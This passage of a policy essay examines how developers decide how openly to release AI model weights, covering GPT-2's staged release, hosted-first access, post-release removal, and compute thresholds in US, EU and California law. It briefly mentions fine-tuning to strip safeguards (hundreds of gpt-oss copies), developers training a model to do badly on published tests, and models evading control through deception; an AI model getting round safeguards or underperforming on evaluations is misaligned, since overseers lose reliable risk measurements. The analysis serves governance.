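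A different purpose would call for a different degree of openness. The weights of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, are free to download, but Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the GPUs recommended for running it cost about $256,000, not including servers. Through the developer's API, a million output tokens (word fragments) cost $1.10. If a release is meant to reach the public, the cheap API matters far more than the download. Reaching the public also depends on which languages the model supports. The documentation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B lists eight, not including Swahili, so publishing the weights does little for someone who speaks only Swahili.

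Almost every improvement in access also helps people with bad intentions. An easy interface lets a doctor or teacher use a model without programming. But Solaiman and colleagues also describe simple apps, built on image models, that minors have used to make sexual images of other minors.

In 2023, the Institute for Security and Technology used a matrix to examine six kinds of risk at seven levels of access, from a fully closed model to a fully open one.

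| Risk | What it means | As access widens |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fraud, disinformation, attacks on infrastructure | Rises |
| Compliance failure | People ignore safeguards and legal limits | Rises |
| Human out of the loop | A model acts without a person checking its decisions | Rises |
| Capability overhang | A model has abilities that its developer didn't foresee | Rises |
| Race to the bottom | Competing developers cut corners on safety | Rises at the highest levels, if the winner takes all |
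| Reinforced bias | A model entrenches prejudice and inequality | Fluctuates |

The matrix doesn't cover purposes. The Institute concentrated on risks because it thought people already understood the benefits of openness fairly well. A developer can consider both purpose and risk by finding the lowest level of openness that serves its purpose and then asking what the next level would add. If the higher level adds risks of malicious use and compliance failure but doesn't help the intended users, the developer has no reason to choose it.

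The purpose also affects which problems deserve attention. A race to the bottom is a particular worry for commercial and national releases, because their sponsors are competing with others. It was probably a minor worry for Pythia, which wasn't competing for a market. Capability overhang makes planning difficult whatever the purpose, because developers can plan only for abilities they know about.

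The matrix is better at showing directions than fine differences between levels. The Institute for Security and Technology relied on its working group's judgment where the literature had gaps and left out the timing of a release.

### Three models and their gates

Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023 for the stated purpose of research, under a non-commercial licence. It decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could have the weights. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the weights leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests.

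The purpose did shape the release, since Meta chose a gated download over a public one. But gating depended on every approved recipient keeping the files private. If only vetted researchers should have a model, the developer needs a form of release that can keep it from everyone else. Hugging Face mentions trusted research environments, in which researchers get full access to a model's components inside an isolated virtual machine but can't take the files away. These environments take a lot of computing power and staff time.

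The leak also had benefits. Developers soon produced variants of LLaMA with new functions, sometimes within days of one another. Hugging Face credits one adaptation, Alpaca, with making the model much more accessible while keeping its performance high. The form of LLaMA's release failed to serve its stated purpose within a week, but that alone doesn't show that the leak did more harm than good. Five months later, Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2, in effect adopting a new purpose. It isn't clear how much the leak influenced that decision.

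StarPII's form of release fits its purpose better. A download is justified because people who want to remove personal data from a dataset would partly defeat the point by sending it to someone else's server. But a model that finds personal data can also help someone collect it. Hugging Face therefore argues that such models need different governance and a more specific group of users, and StarPII's developers put it behind a gate. The gate is no stronger than LLaMA's, but it deters casual misuse.

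GPT-4chan shows why a host shouldn't rely on stated purposes alone. A developer could present a model that produces hate speech as a tool for studying or detecting it, perhaps truthfully, and Hugging Face accepts that some models of this kind have legitimate users. But when the company explains why it limited GPT-4chan, it cites how the developer trained the model and what the model tends to produce, and doesn't discuss the developer's intentions. This seems the right test, because an uploader can claim any purpose, so the host needs something it can check, such as the model's behaviour. Hugging Face adds that its past decisions also considered the design process and the training data, since evaluations can miss the social context in which people will use a model.

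The test doesn't account for what other people do with a model, however. Someone can fine-tune a broadly useful model for harassment even if the original developer had a respectable purpose. Developers can make such misuse harder by filtering the training data, as the makers of StarCoder 2, a code-writing model, did when they removed known malware.

### Licences that limit what people may do

A developer can write its purpose into the licence as a rule for users. For example, the OpenRAIL licences contain clauses about use, and Cohere released its Command-R model for research only. Alibaba gave the smaller models in its Qwen2 family permissive licences and the larger ones stricter licences.

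Such terms weaken a model's claim to be open. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), in its comment to NTIA, would reserve the word "open" for models that anyone may use for any purpose, and would call a model with a non-commercial licence partially open. EleutherAI's executive director, cited by Basdevant and colleagues, argues that custom licences hurt the wider community of developers.

People with something to lose are the most likely to obey a licence. When Hugging Face launched HuggingChat, a public chatbot based on LLaMA, in 2023, it was unclear whether anyone could use it commercially, because LLaMA had no commercial licence. A fraudster with the leaked weights would have been unlikely to care about the licence. Solaiman and colleagues warn that customised licences are hard for ordinary users to understand and for developers to enforce. CyberScoop's *Open access to AI foundational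 models poses various security and compliance risks* quotes the Institute for Security and Technology's concern that users can alter fully open models "beyond the jurisdiction" of any enforcement authority.

A restrictive licence can therefore serve a commercial purpose quite well. Meta can find out whether a company with 700 million users has built a product on Llama 2, and the company has lawyers who will read the terms. A licence does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, so a developer shouldn't count it as a safeguard in a risk estimate.

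### Does a purpose matter once the weights are public?

People who download a model can use it for purposes the developer didn't intend. A coding model published for small firms, for example, will also write code for criminals. A risk estimate therefore has to cover every plausible use, however narrow the stated purpose.

This objection is correct about what happens after the download, but a stated purpose is useful earlier, when the developer chooses between a download and something less open. If the aim is to let the public try an image generator, a hosted service is enough, and the developer needs another reason to publish the weights. When the purpose requires a public download, as it might for a commercial ecosystem, stating it does little beyond limiting what goes into the package.

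A vague statement of purpose, such as "to advance innovation", doesn't help a company choose how open a release should be, because it would justify any release. In a useful statement, the company names the intended users, describes what they will do with the model, and explains why a less open release wouldn't work for them. A company could also decide to release a model openly and then invent a purpose for it. This would be harder to do convincingly if the company had to date the statement and show it to an outsider before it had the test results.

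Many releases have several purposes, and Basdevant and colleagues stress that the motives for openness aren't mutually exclusive. A single release has to be open enough for its most demanding purpose, which pushes developers towards openness. A developer that wants to help auditors, small firms and the public could give each group a different form of access instead of publishing everything, with weights for vetted auditors, fine-tuning through an API for firms and a chat service for the public.

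A harder problem is that some of the best uses are unplanned. The list by Basdevant and colleagues includes fostering "the unexpected or the unimagined", and Solaiman and colleagues warn that choosing users by priority fields may exclude people who would have made unforeseen contributions. For example, a list of purposes drawn up before the release of GLM-5.2 might well have missed Hugging Face's use of the model to investigate a break-in. If a model adds very little risk, the chance of such uses is probably reason enough to publish it. As the added risk grows, it becomes more important that the developer can name benefits that depend on having the weights.

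Stating the purpose before a release also lets reviewers check later whether the release achieved it. Suppose the company in the example writes that it expects 200 small firms to be running its coding model on their own machines by December 2027, mostly because their contracts rule out an API. If a survey then finds only 20 such firms, most of which could have used an API, the company has lost its main argument for publishing the weights of the next version, though it can't withdraw the weights it has already released.

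## When should a release decision be reviewed, and what can a review still change?

A company that surveys its users a year after a release may not learn until then that it misjudged the decision. It could review the decision sooner, either on dates set in advance or whenever a specified event occurs, though each approach misses things the other would catch.

### Reviews by date and reviews by event

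A calendar review takes place on a fixed date, whatever has happened since the last one. A review trigger is an event that calls for an immediate review, such as the release of a strong rival model or a serious incident.

The company from the risk register example, which publishes its weights on 1 December 2026, illustrates how much the interval matters. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months in general ability. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January 2027 that no earlier model had. If that gap holds for this ability, an open model will have it on 1 May.

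| Date in 2027 | State of the technology | With quarterly reviews | With an annual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Only closed models have the ability | The company learns of it with two months left to prepare | No review |
| 1 June | An open model has had it for a month | The company updates its list of rivals | No review |
| 1 September | Open models match the closed models of May | The company sees three months of change | No review |
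| 1 December | Open models match the closed models of August | The company sees three months of change | The company learns of the ability seven months after anyone could download it |

Other dates would give other delays, but in general defenders have a four-month warning period, when only closed models have the ability. Quarterly reviews are three months apart, so at least one always falls within that period, with an average of two and a half months left. An annual review has only a one-in-three chance of falling within it. Reviews can provide this warning only if reviewers look at closed models as well as open ones. If the gap between closed and open models shrinks below three months, even quarterly reviews will sometimes come too late.

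A stronger rival probably reduces the risk that the company's current model adds, but the company still needs this information for its next release and to warn defenders. It should also test the old weights with the newest agent software.

Reviews held only on fixed dates pick up changes late. A company that reviewed its cybersecurity baseline on 1 July and 1 October 2026 would have learned of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 only weeks after the second of them came out. If it had instead reviewed the baseline whenever a new open model beat the current best, each release would have prompted a review.

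Triggers miss slow changes and any events that nobody thought to name. For example, a trigger that required each new open model to be clearly better than the last might never have gone off between July 2025 and April 2026, because the steps on Epoch AI's index were so small. Somebody also has to notice the event, and the developer may never learn of misuse on private hardware.

A sensible compromise is to check briefly each quarter for new rivals, tools, prices and incidents, and to run a full round of harmful retraining and testing once a year or after a trigger. The quarterly check should also cover whether the triggers still make sense.

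### GPT-2, one size at a time

The best-documented attempt to review a release in stages began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It therefore published only a much smaller version and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions with time in between to study the effects.

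| Stage in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model | What OpenAI said about the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers can experiment while the full model stays private |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others can train something similar, and the risk is well below the full model's |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Partners are studying this version and the full one |
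| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | The text is barely more credible than the previous version's, and there is no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help this took, and how soon others might replicate the model. It also looked for signs of misuse and for demand from people with good uses for it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full report, describes partnerships that let outside researchers study versions before the public had them. As OpenAI announced in August, Cornell University was studying how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism was studying use by extremists. The University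 of Oregon was examining bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing how well statistical methods detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, Cornell's credibility scores made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model, because readers gave its text 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 they gave the 774-million-parameter version.

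That last step added only 0.19 points, but the 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07, so the total rise since May was 0.84, more than four times as large. The company mainly compared each stage with the one before it, and a series of small increases can go unnoticed that way.

The other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text. In August the company had estimated that a usable system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no working code or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

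By August, meanwhile, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student at the Technical University of Munich had announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his version on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He evidently did not publish it, because OpenAI wrote in August that nobody had yet released a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Then Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, released the weights of their own copy, made at Brown University while OpenAI was still withholding the original. The computing would have cost about $50,000, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

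By November, withholding the full model could no longer achieve much. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, and said it had kept to its original plan in order to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

### How people read the result

Some critics doubted that the danger was real. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the Keras deep learning library, was among those who called OpenAI's decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF took no position on the decision, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

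Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, argued in its article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that secrecy suits technologies that destroy things, such as weapons, but not those that deceive people. He wrote that Photoshop did little lasting damage because everyone knows photographs can be faked. He also thought GPT-2's text was too incoherent to be directly useful to criminals, but later admitted that he had linked to the wrong samples and that the right ones were much better.

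Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried less about long fake articles than about large numbers of short comments that create a false appearance of public support. He thought knowing about such fakes wouldn't help much, since people can't stop relying on written language as they might stop trusting photographs. He expected a copy of the model to be online within a few months, but thought refusing to release it would still put pressure on lawmakers and give researchers practice on a fairly harmless case.

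*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, August 2019) reports three views of the staged release. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI, called it a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown researchers, objected that it slowed work on countermeasures, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text they generate. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay did little because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

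Huyen's view seems about right. The feared wave of misuse didn't appear during those nine months, but we would expect that whether the delay had worked or the model had never been very dangerous. We can't tell which, because there was no GPT-2 released all at once for comparison. The clearer benefit was that the partners replaced some guesses about persuasion and detection with measurements before the largest version was public.

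### Hosted access first, weights last

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the weights of progressively larger versions. It could not undo any of these releases, and how people used a small version was only indirect evidence about a larger one. A developer can instead widen access to a single model in stages and publish the weights last. It can then withdraw access at any point before publication, and the evidence it gathers is about the same model it may publish.

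Barrett and colleagues, in their 2025 guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, recommend that a developer start with closed or structured access and publish the weights only once it is sufficiently confident that it can manage the risks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes similar steps. The developer first gives trusted partners or the public access to the model through an API while it looks for dangerous features, and may then do more safety training. It releases the weights only if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

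Barrett and colleagues also say that before an open release, testers should try to undo the safeguards by fine-tuning, as an attacker with the weights could. Testers should examine an early version of the model and then repeat the work on the final one, because the developer's last round of training can introduce new weaknesses. The guidance quotes Anthropic's estimate that experts need 100 hours or more with a model to understand its abilities in a single field.

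Solaiman notes that there is no standard length for the hosted stage, and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 less than two weeks after it first offered the model through an API. That is long enough to find some technical faults but hardly long enough to learn how people misuse a model, so a short hosted stage can look like a review without providing much of the benefit.

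A developer can also delay a release to run more tests while the model is still private. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) recounts that OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety testing. OpenAI published the weights in August, and it is unclear whether the extra tests changed the model or only confirmed the decision to release it. Users waited a few extra weeks for access, a short delay compared with the months they might wait under a full staged release.

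Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured the model against a changing standard, under its own internal framework and without external oversight. However, SecureBio took part in some of the biology tests, so outsiders did see evidence, though OpenAI alone decided what that evidence justified.

### What remains possible after publication

A review before publication can stop or delay a release, reduce what it includes, or lead to a less open form of release. Once the weights are public, a review can still lead to six kinds of action.

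| Action | Who it can reach | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts remove or gate the model | People who haven't downloaded it and look there first | People with copies, and users of file-sharing networks |
| The developer or a host publishes a warning | Adopters who read the model's page | Anyone who wants the fault, or got the model elsewhere |
| The developer publishes a safer successor | Users who would upgrade anyway | Attackers, and firms that need a fixed version |
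| The developer changes the licence for later versions | Law-abiding users of those versions | People who keep using the old version |
| Software makers, DNA suppliers and others strengthen defences | Possible victims, whichever model the attacker uses | Victims of harms that no defender can intercept |
| The developer decides differently about the next model | Everyone, because nobody has those weights yet | People with copies of the current model |

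People usually think first of having the host remove the model. In its comment to NTIA, Hugging Face argued that a well-run platform can add warnings, move users to safer models, restrict access or remove a model, and so drastically reduce its availability. This is the host's own claim, and nobody seems to have counted the copies of a model before and after a removal.

Known cases suggest that removing a released model has limited effect. After Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2, for example, other people uploaded it to the same platform again. A platform can recognise identical files fairly easily, but a compressed or fine-tuned copy is a different file, and its uploader can rename it. Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, and taking down OpenAI's official page would leave them all in place. Hugging Face also concedes that for models shared over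 peer-to-peer networks, updates and removals often depend on other channels of communication.

Removing a model from the main platform can still be worthwhile. Many users take whatever the platform offers, so the model will reach fewer of them. Removal helps most against harms that casual users cause, such as sexual images of acquaintances, and does very little against a criminal group that already has the weights.

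Closed models are easier to withdraw than open ones, though the difference is somewhat smaller than it appears. Hugging Face points out that a company can delete a model behind an API but may be reluctant to once a popular product depends on it. A developer of open weights can do less about a model after release, but may also have less to lose by admitting a fault in it.

For serious misuse, the most useful actions are probably to improve defences and decide differently about the next model, because neither requires finding copies of the released model. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of DNA orders and stronger cybersecurity at critical infrastructure, led by experts in each field. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers routinely assess how new technologies affect chemical weapons treaties. A developer's review should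 therefore give such experts usable information, such as a description of the new ability and an estimate of when it will be widely available.

### Who should carry out the review?

The developer knows its model best but also has the most reason to approve a release. Barrett and colleagues want testers who are separate enough from development to be fairly unbiased. To encourage independent researchers, they also favour paying bounties for the faults they find and promising not to penalise good-faith testing.

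Before a model is released, outsiders can test only what the developer lets them see, and a tester who publishes an embarrassing result may fear losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors decide who gets early access. A board could also admit testers the developer wouldn't have thought of, such as speakers of languages that the developer's staff don't know.

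Once an open model is published, anyone can download and test it without permission, including the British and American government institutes and any university laboratory with enough GPUs. Outside reviewers therefore have access but are short of money, and they have no power over what the developer does next. A workable division of labour would have an outside team run the tests and publish the results, while a named senior manager at the developer decides what to do and has to respond to the findings in writing.

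### What developers promise

OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 was unusually specific by today's standards. The company set a date for a public discussion and kept it. In August, it said that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan for the full model, which it had not yet released. OpenAI made no comparable promise to act on the versions it had already published, and it had little power to do so.

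The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai covers open weights in more detail than any other current framework, but most of its triggers for new tests are changes made by the developer. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers update their main risk assessments at every major decision to proceed. Developers who did this would review their next model, but not necessarily the previous one.

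According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Anyone reviewing those models later would have no original estimate to check. Few developers, if any, seem to have publicly promised to retest published weights on fixed dates.

### Criteria that other people can plan around

Reviews can make it harder for others to plan. A start-up that builds on a developer's open models may spend a year preparing for the next version, then learn that the developer has changed its standards and will offer that version only through an API. Rivals and researchers face the same uncertainty. If the criteria can change at each review, a developer could also tighten them to protect its sales while claiming to act out of caution.

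In 2019, Hugh Zhang proposed that OpenAI commit to publishing GPT-2 by a specific date. A fixed date would have made planning easy, but it would have removed the point of studying the model in the meantime, since the weights would have come out whatever anyone found. Zelikman doubted that any fixed number of months would be enough for lawmakers and researchers to deal with the implications.

It seems better to fix the date of the decision and the criteria for it, while leaving the outcome open. OpenAI did half of this in 2019. It kept its six-month date and listed the factors it would consider, but it didn't say how much each factor counted, so outsiders couldn't predict the result. The company from the register example could be more definite:

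- It will decide on 1 June 2027 whether to publish the weights of its next version.
- It will publish them if a retrained copy leads the best open model of December 2026 by less than 5 points on laboratory troubleshooting, and if a working browser exploit costs at least $500.
- It will give 90 days' notice of any change to these figures, unless a serious incident requires an immediate change, and will publish its reasons either way.

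Fixing the comparison date addresses the complaint about a moving target, but the date has to be updated eventually. After a few years, every new model would fail the comparison, including models much weaker than those anyone could already download. The company could update the comparison set each December and show results against both the old and new sets.

Publishing criteria also lets a developer's own engineers see which tests will be used, and they may train the model to do badly on those tests without making it any safer. To make this harder, the company can announce the type of test and the pass mark but leave the questions with an outside team. The company also needs the exception for serious incidents, because criteria written in 2026 can't cover a danger nobody discovers until 2027. Outsiders can compare the company's stated reasons with the incident to judge whether it is abusing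 that exception.

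## Can a legal threshold written today still pick out risky models later?

A company can change its release criteria with 90 days' notice. Legislators usually need much longer, so a number in a law may stay out of date for years. In 2024 NTIA asked about one such number, the cutoff of 10^26 training operations in President Biden's executive order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. But California has since written the same cutoff into a statute, and the European Union has a cutoff of 10^25.

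### The four parts of a threshold

In its comment to NTIA, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group divided a threshold into four parts: the property a rule is about, the measure that represents it, the cutoff on that measure, and the action that follows when a model exceeds the cutoff.

| Part | In Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Property of concern | Ability at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health |
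| Measure | Total computing operations in training |
| Value | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Action | The developer reports to the government on its training, its protection of the weights and its safety tests |

The working group might fill in the first row differently, since it lists computing resources as a possible property, alongside performance and effects on society. But the order defined dual-use models by what they can do and used computation as a convenient stand-in. Officials can correct a wrong value, but no value will separate the risky models from the rest if the measure no longer follows the property.

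How accurate a threshold has to be depends on what it triggers. The executive order required developers to report, and one that filed an unnecessary report lost only some staff time. If the same threshold had decided who may publish weights, an error would have either kept a harmless model from the public or allowed the release of a dangerous one, which could not be undone.

A rule can use a test of a model's abilities as the action it requires (a developer that exceeds 10^26 operations must run the test) or as the measure that triggers an action (a developer whose model scores above 60% must take further steps). People who say that tests are better than compute may mean either, and the two proposals have different weaknesses.

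### How training compute and risk come apart

Engineers estimate the training computation of a language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of word fragments it trained on, then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports the same figure from the Austrian regulator RTR. The model is therefore above the European threshold but well below the American one.

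Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. The data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so the rate for a particular dangerous ability today could lie outside that range.

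Suppose a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations takes effect when it takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train a model with a certain ability. The table shows how long the law would continue to cover new models with that ability.

| Computation needed halves every | Falls to 10^26 after | Falls to 10^25 after | Needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 10 months | 27 months | 2.7 × 10^24 |
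| 8 months | 16 months | 43 months | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 14 months | 28 months | 75 months | 6.7 × 10^25 |

Even at the slowest of the three rates, a developer could produce the ability by the third year without crossing the threshold. The difference between the rates matters a great deal to anyone drafting the law, because the threshold might remain effective for less than a year or for more than two.

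OpenAI thought gpt-oss-120b capable enough to need worst-case tests before release, yet the computation used to train it was probably below both thresholds. Training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which carry out at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision most developers use, so the total was probably no more than 7.6 × 10^24 operations.

Distillation further widens the gap between a model's training computation and its ability. A model trained on another's outputs can acquire much of that model's ability with a fraction of the computation, and its total doesn't include the computation used to train the first model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that, in a related case, EU guidelines still count smaller or more efficient variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose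 if the larger model was. This rule determines only whether the basic duties apply.

Training compute also leaves out what happens after release. A user can let a model reason for longer or try a task hundreds of times, and falling prices make this affordable to more people. Fine-tuning barely changes the total. If a model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and someone uses a run one ten-thousandth as large to make it answer questions it used to refuse, the total rises only to 5.0005 × 10^25.

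Narrow models can be risky at a much smaller scale than general ones. Meta told NTIA that it had published only a demo and a paper for Audiobox, its audio generator, and had limited the model to a small group of researchers because such tools could help people impersonate someone's voice. Biden's order covered one kind of narrow model by setting a threshold a thousand times lower than the general one for models trained on biological sequences. Officials could set that threshold because they had already thought of the danger, and the order had no equivalent for voices or images.

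Over time, some dangerous abilities become possible in models below a fixed threshold, while more and more models exceed it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the following months.

A government that uses a training-compute threshold to identify the most advanced models has to raise it as training runs grow, but one that wants to keep covering a particular ability has to lower it as training becomes more efficient. Open models tend to reach an ability some months after closed models do, often with less computation. A threshold that rises with the most advanced models could therefore exempt open models at about the time they acquire the abilities that originally worried legislators.

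### The case for counting operations anyway

A developer knows the size of a training run before it starts. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the EU's AI Act relies on this, because developers must plan their computing resources in advance. Test results arrive when the model is nearly finished, perhaps a few weeks before the company intends to publish the weights. If the developer notifies a regulator at the start of training, the regulator has months to find qualified testers.

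A compute threshold is also harder to dispute than a description of what a model can do. Stout (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, objects that Biden's definition of dual-use models included those that could evade human control through deception, which an official might stretch to cover nearly any general-purpose system that generates text. Two engineers with the same records should agree fairly closely on how many operations a training run took. A company can't lower that count by teaching its model to fail a test, and regulators can apply the threshold without knowing in advance what the danger will be.

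Those records belong to the developer, though. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. Open weights allow only part of that check, because anyone can count the parameters in the file but can't tell from it how many word fragments the developer trained on.

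Compute is therefore most useful as a filter for choosing which models to examine. The threshold can be set cautiously low, since a harmless model that crosses it only undergoes an unnecessary examination.

### What the commenters wanted instead

In its answer to NTIA's Question 8, Meta argued that policy "should not fossilize in hard law obligations based on technology itself". It wanted rules that focus on a model's final use and divide responsibility among its developer, the companies that adapt or deploy it, and its end users. It thought that rules written before common standards had matured would be redundant at best. It also said that the amount of compute isn't a useful proxy for risk over time, partly because small fine-tuned models could be just as dangerous. But elsewhere in its comment, Meta asked for standard evaluations with thresholds attached.

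Meta had published Llama 2 and would have benefited from rules that shifted part of the burden to people who build on or use its models. Its position is still reasonable for ordinary uses, since a model that writes advertisements needs different safeguards from one that decides on welfare benefits. It is weaker against deliberate misuse of downloaded weights, because nobody can observe the use until it has caused harm. Meta also made its own decision on Audiobox before any misuse, based on what the technology could do.

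Hugging Face argued that no single variable would reliably measure a model's capability, and that companies would adapt to any threshold. It told NTIA to start with voluntary reporting, in which developers list the repeatable evaluations they have run, so that regulators could learn before imposing requirements. Stricter duties would then depend on how people use the model and whether it is a research project or a commercial product. Hugging Face still wanted some mandatory disclosure for models above a base level, and transparency requirements for every commercial product. Models that have very many users or use extensive cloud computing would get extra scrutiny, including security audits.

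Hugging Face hosts other people's models, so it had an interest in avoiding a hard threshold that it might have to enforce. The extra scrutiny it proposed would fall mostly on large hosted services. Its doubts about evaluations were fair in 2024, when few good ones existed. Voluntary reporting is weak because the developers who report are likely to be the careful ones. The makers of several strong open models released after gpt-oss presented no comparable evaluations.

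The working group proposed combining several measures, including compute, scores on specific benchmarks, and how far a model has become part of society. It wanted degrees of scrutiny instead of a single cutoff, and it too called for mandatory disclosure by developers. It also told the government to say which threats it was worried about, since officials need to know this to choose a sensible measure. The group's 23 members signed in a personal capacity, and several worked for AI developers or for Hugging Face. The proposal is the most complete of the three but the hardest to apply, because the group gave no values for the measures and didn't explain how to combine them when they give different results.

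Two other comments questioned the categories themselves. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, a consumer advocacy group's submission, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) doubted that "foundation model" would last as a legal category. They wrote that regulators liked the category because there were few such models and each was expensive, but smaller models were catching up and starting to run on consumer hardware. Stout warned that a fixed definition of openness would tie the rules to the time it was written, and preferred to respond to actual harms and revise the rules step by step. That approach suits a service that a company can correct after the first complaints, but thousands of people may already have copies of published weights by the time the first harm is proven.

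### How the EU can change its number

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

Officials can override the presumption for a single model without changing the threshold. According to Pinsent Masons, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has done so. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but Technology's Legal Edge says this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can also designate a model below the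 threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria.

The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which lets it amend specified parts of a law without passing a new one. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and they can extend this by another three. Article 51 requires the Commission to act "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators. According to the 2024 explanation, the goal is to keep singling out the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold is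 more likely to rise than fall.

The Commission has discussed changing the compute threshold for more than a year. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the July amendments to the AI Act left the duties for general-purpose models in force. There is no sign that the Commission had changed the threshold by late November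 2026.

The delay matters more now that the Commission can fine companies, a power it gained on 2 August 2026. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the law, saying it can keep up with technical change.

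Open-source developers who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the AI Act's documentation duties, but Arab48 notes that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Duties on copyright and on summarising the training data apply either way. The developer of an open model that crosses the 10^25 line therefore loses the exemption and also takes on extra duties. Some of those duties fit open weights badly. Protecting the weights from theft is useful only until the developer publishes them, and incident reporting is difficult because the developer will hear of few incidents on machines it can't see.

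### How California can change its number

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report with each new one and report critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law makes no general exception for open weights.

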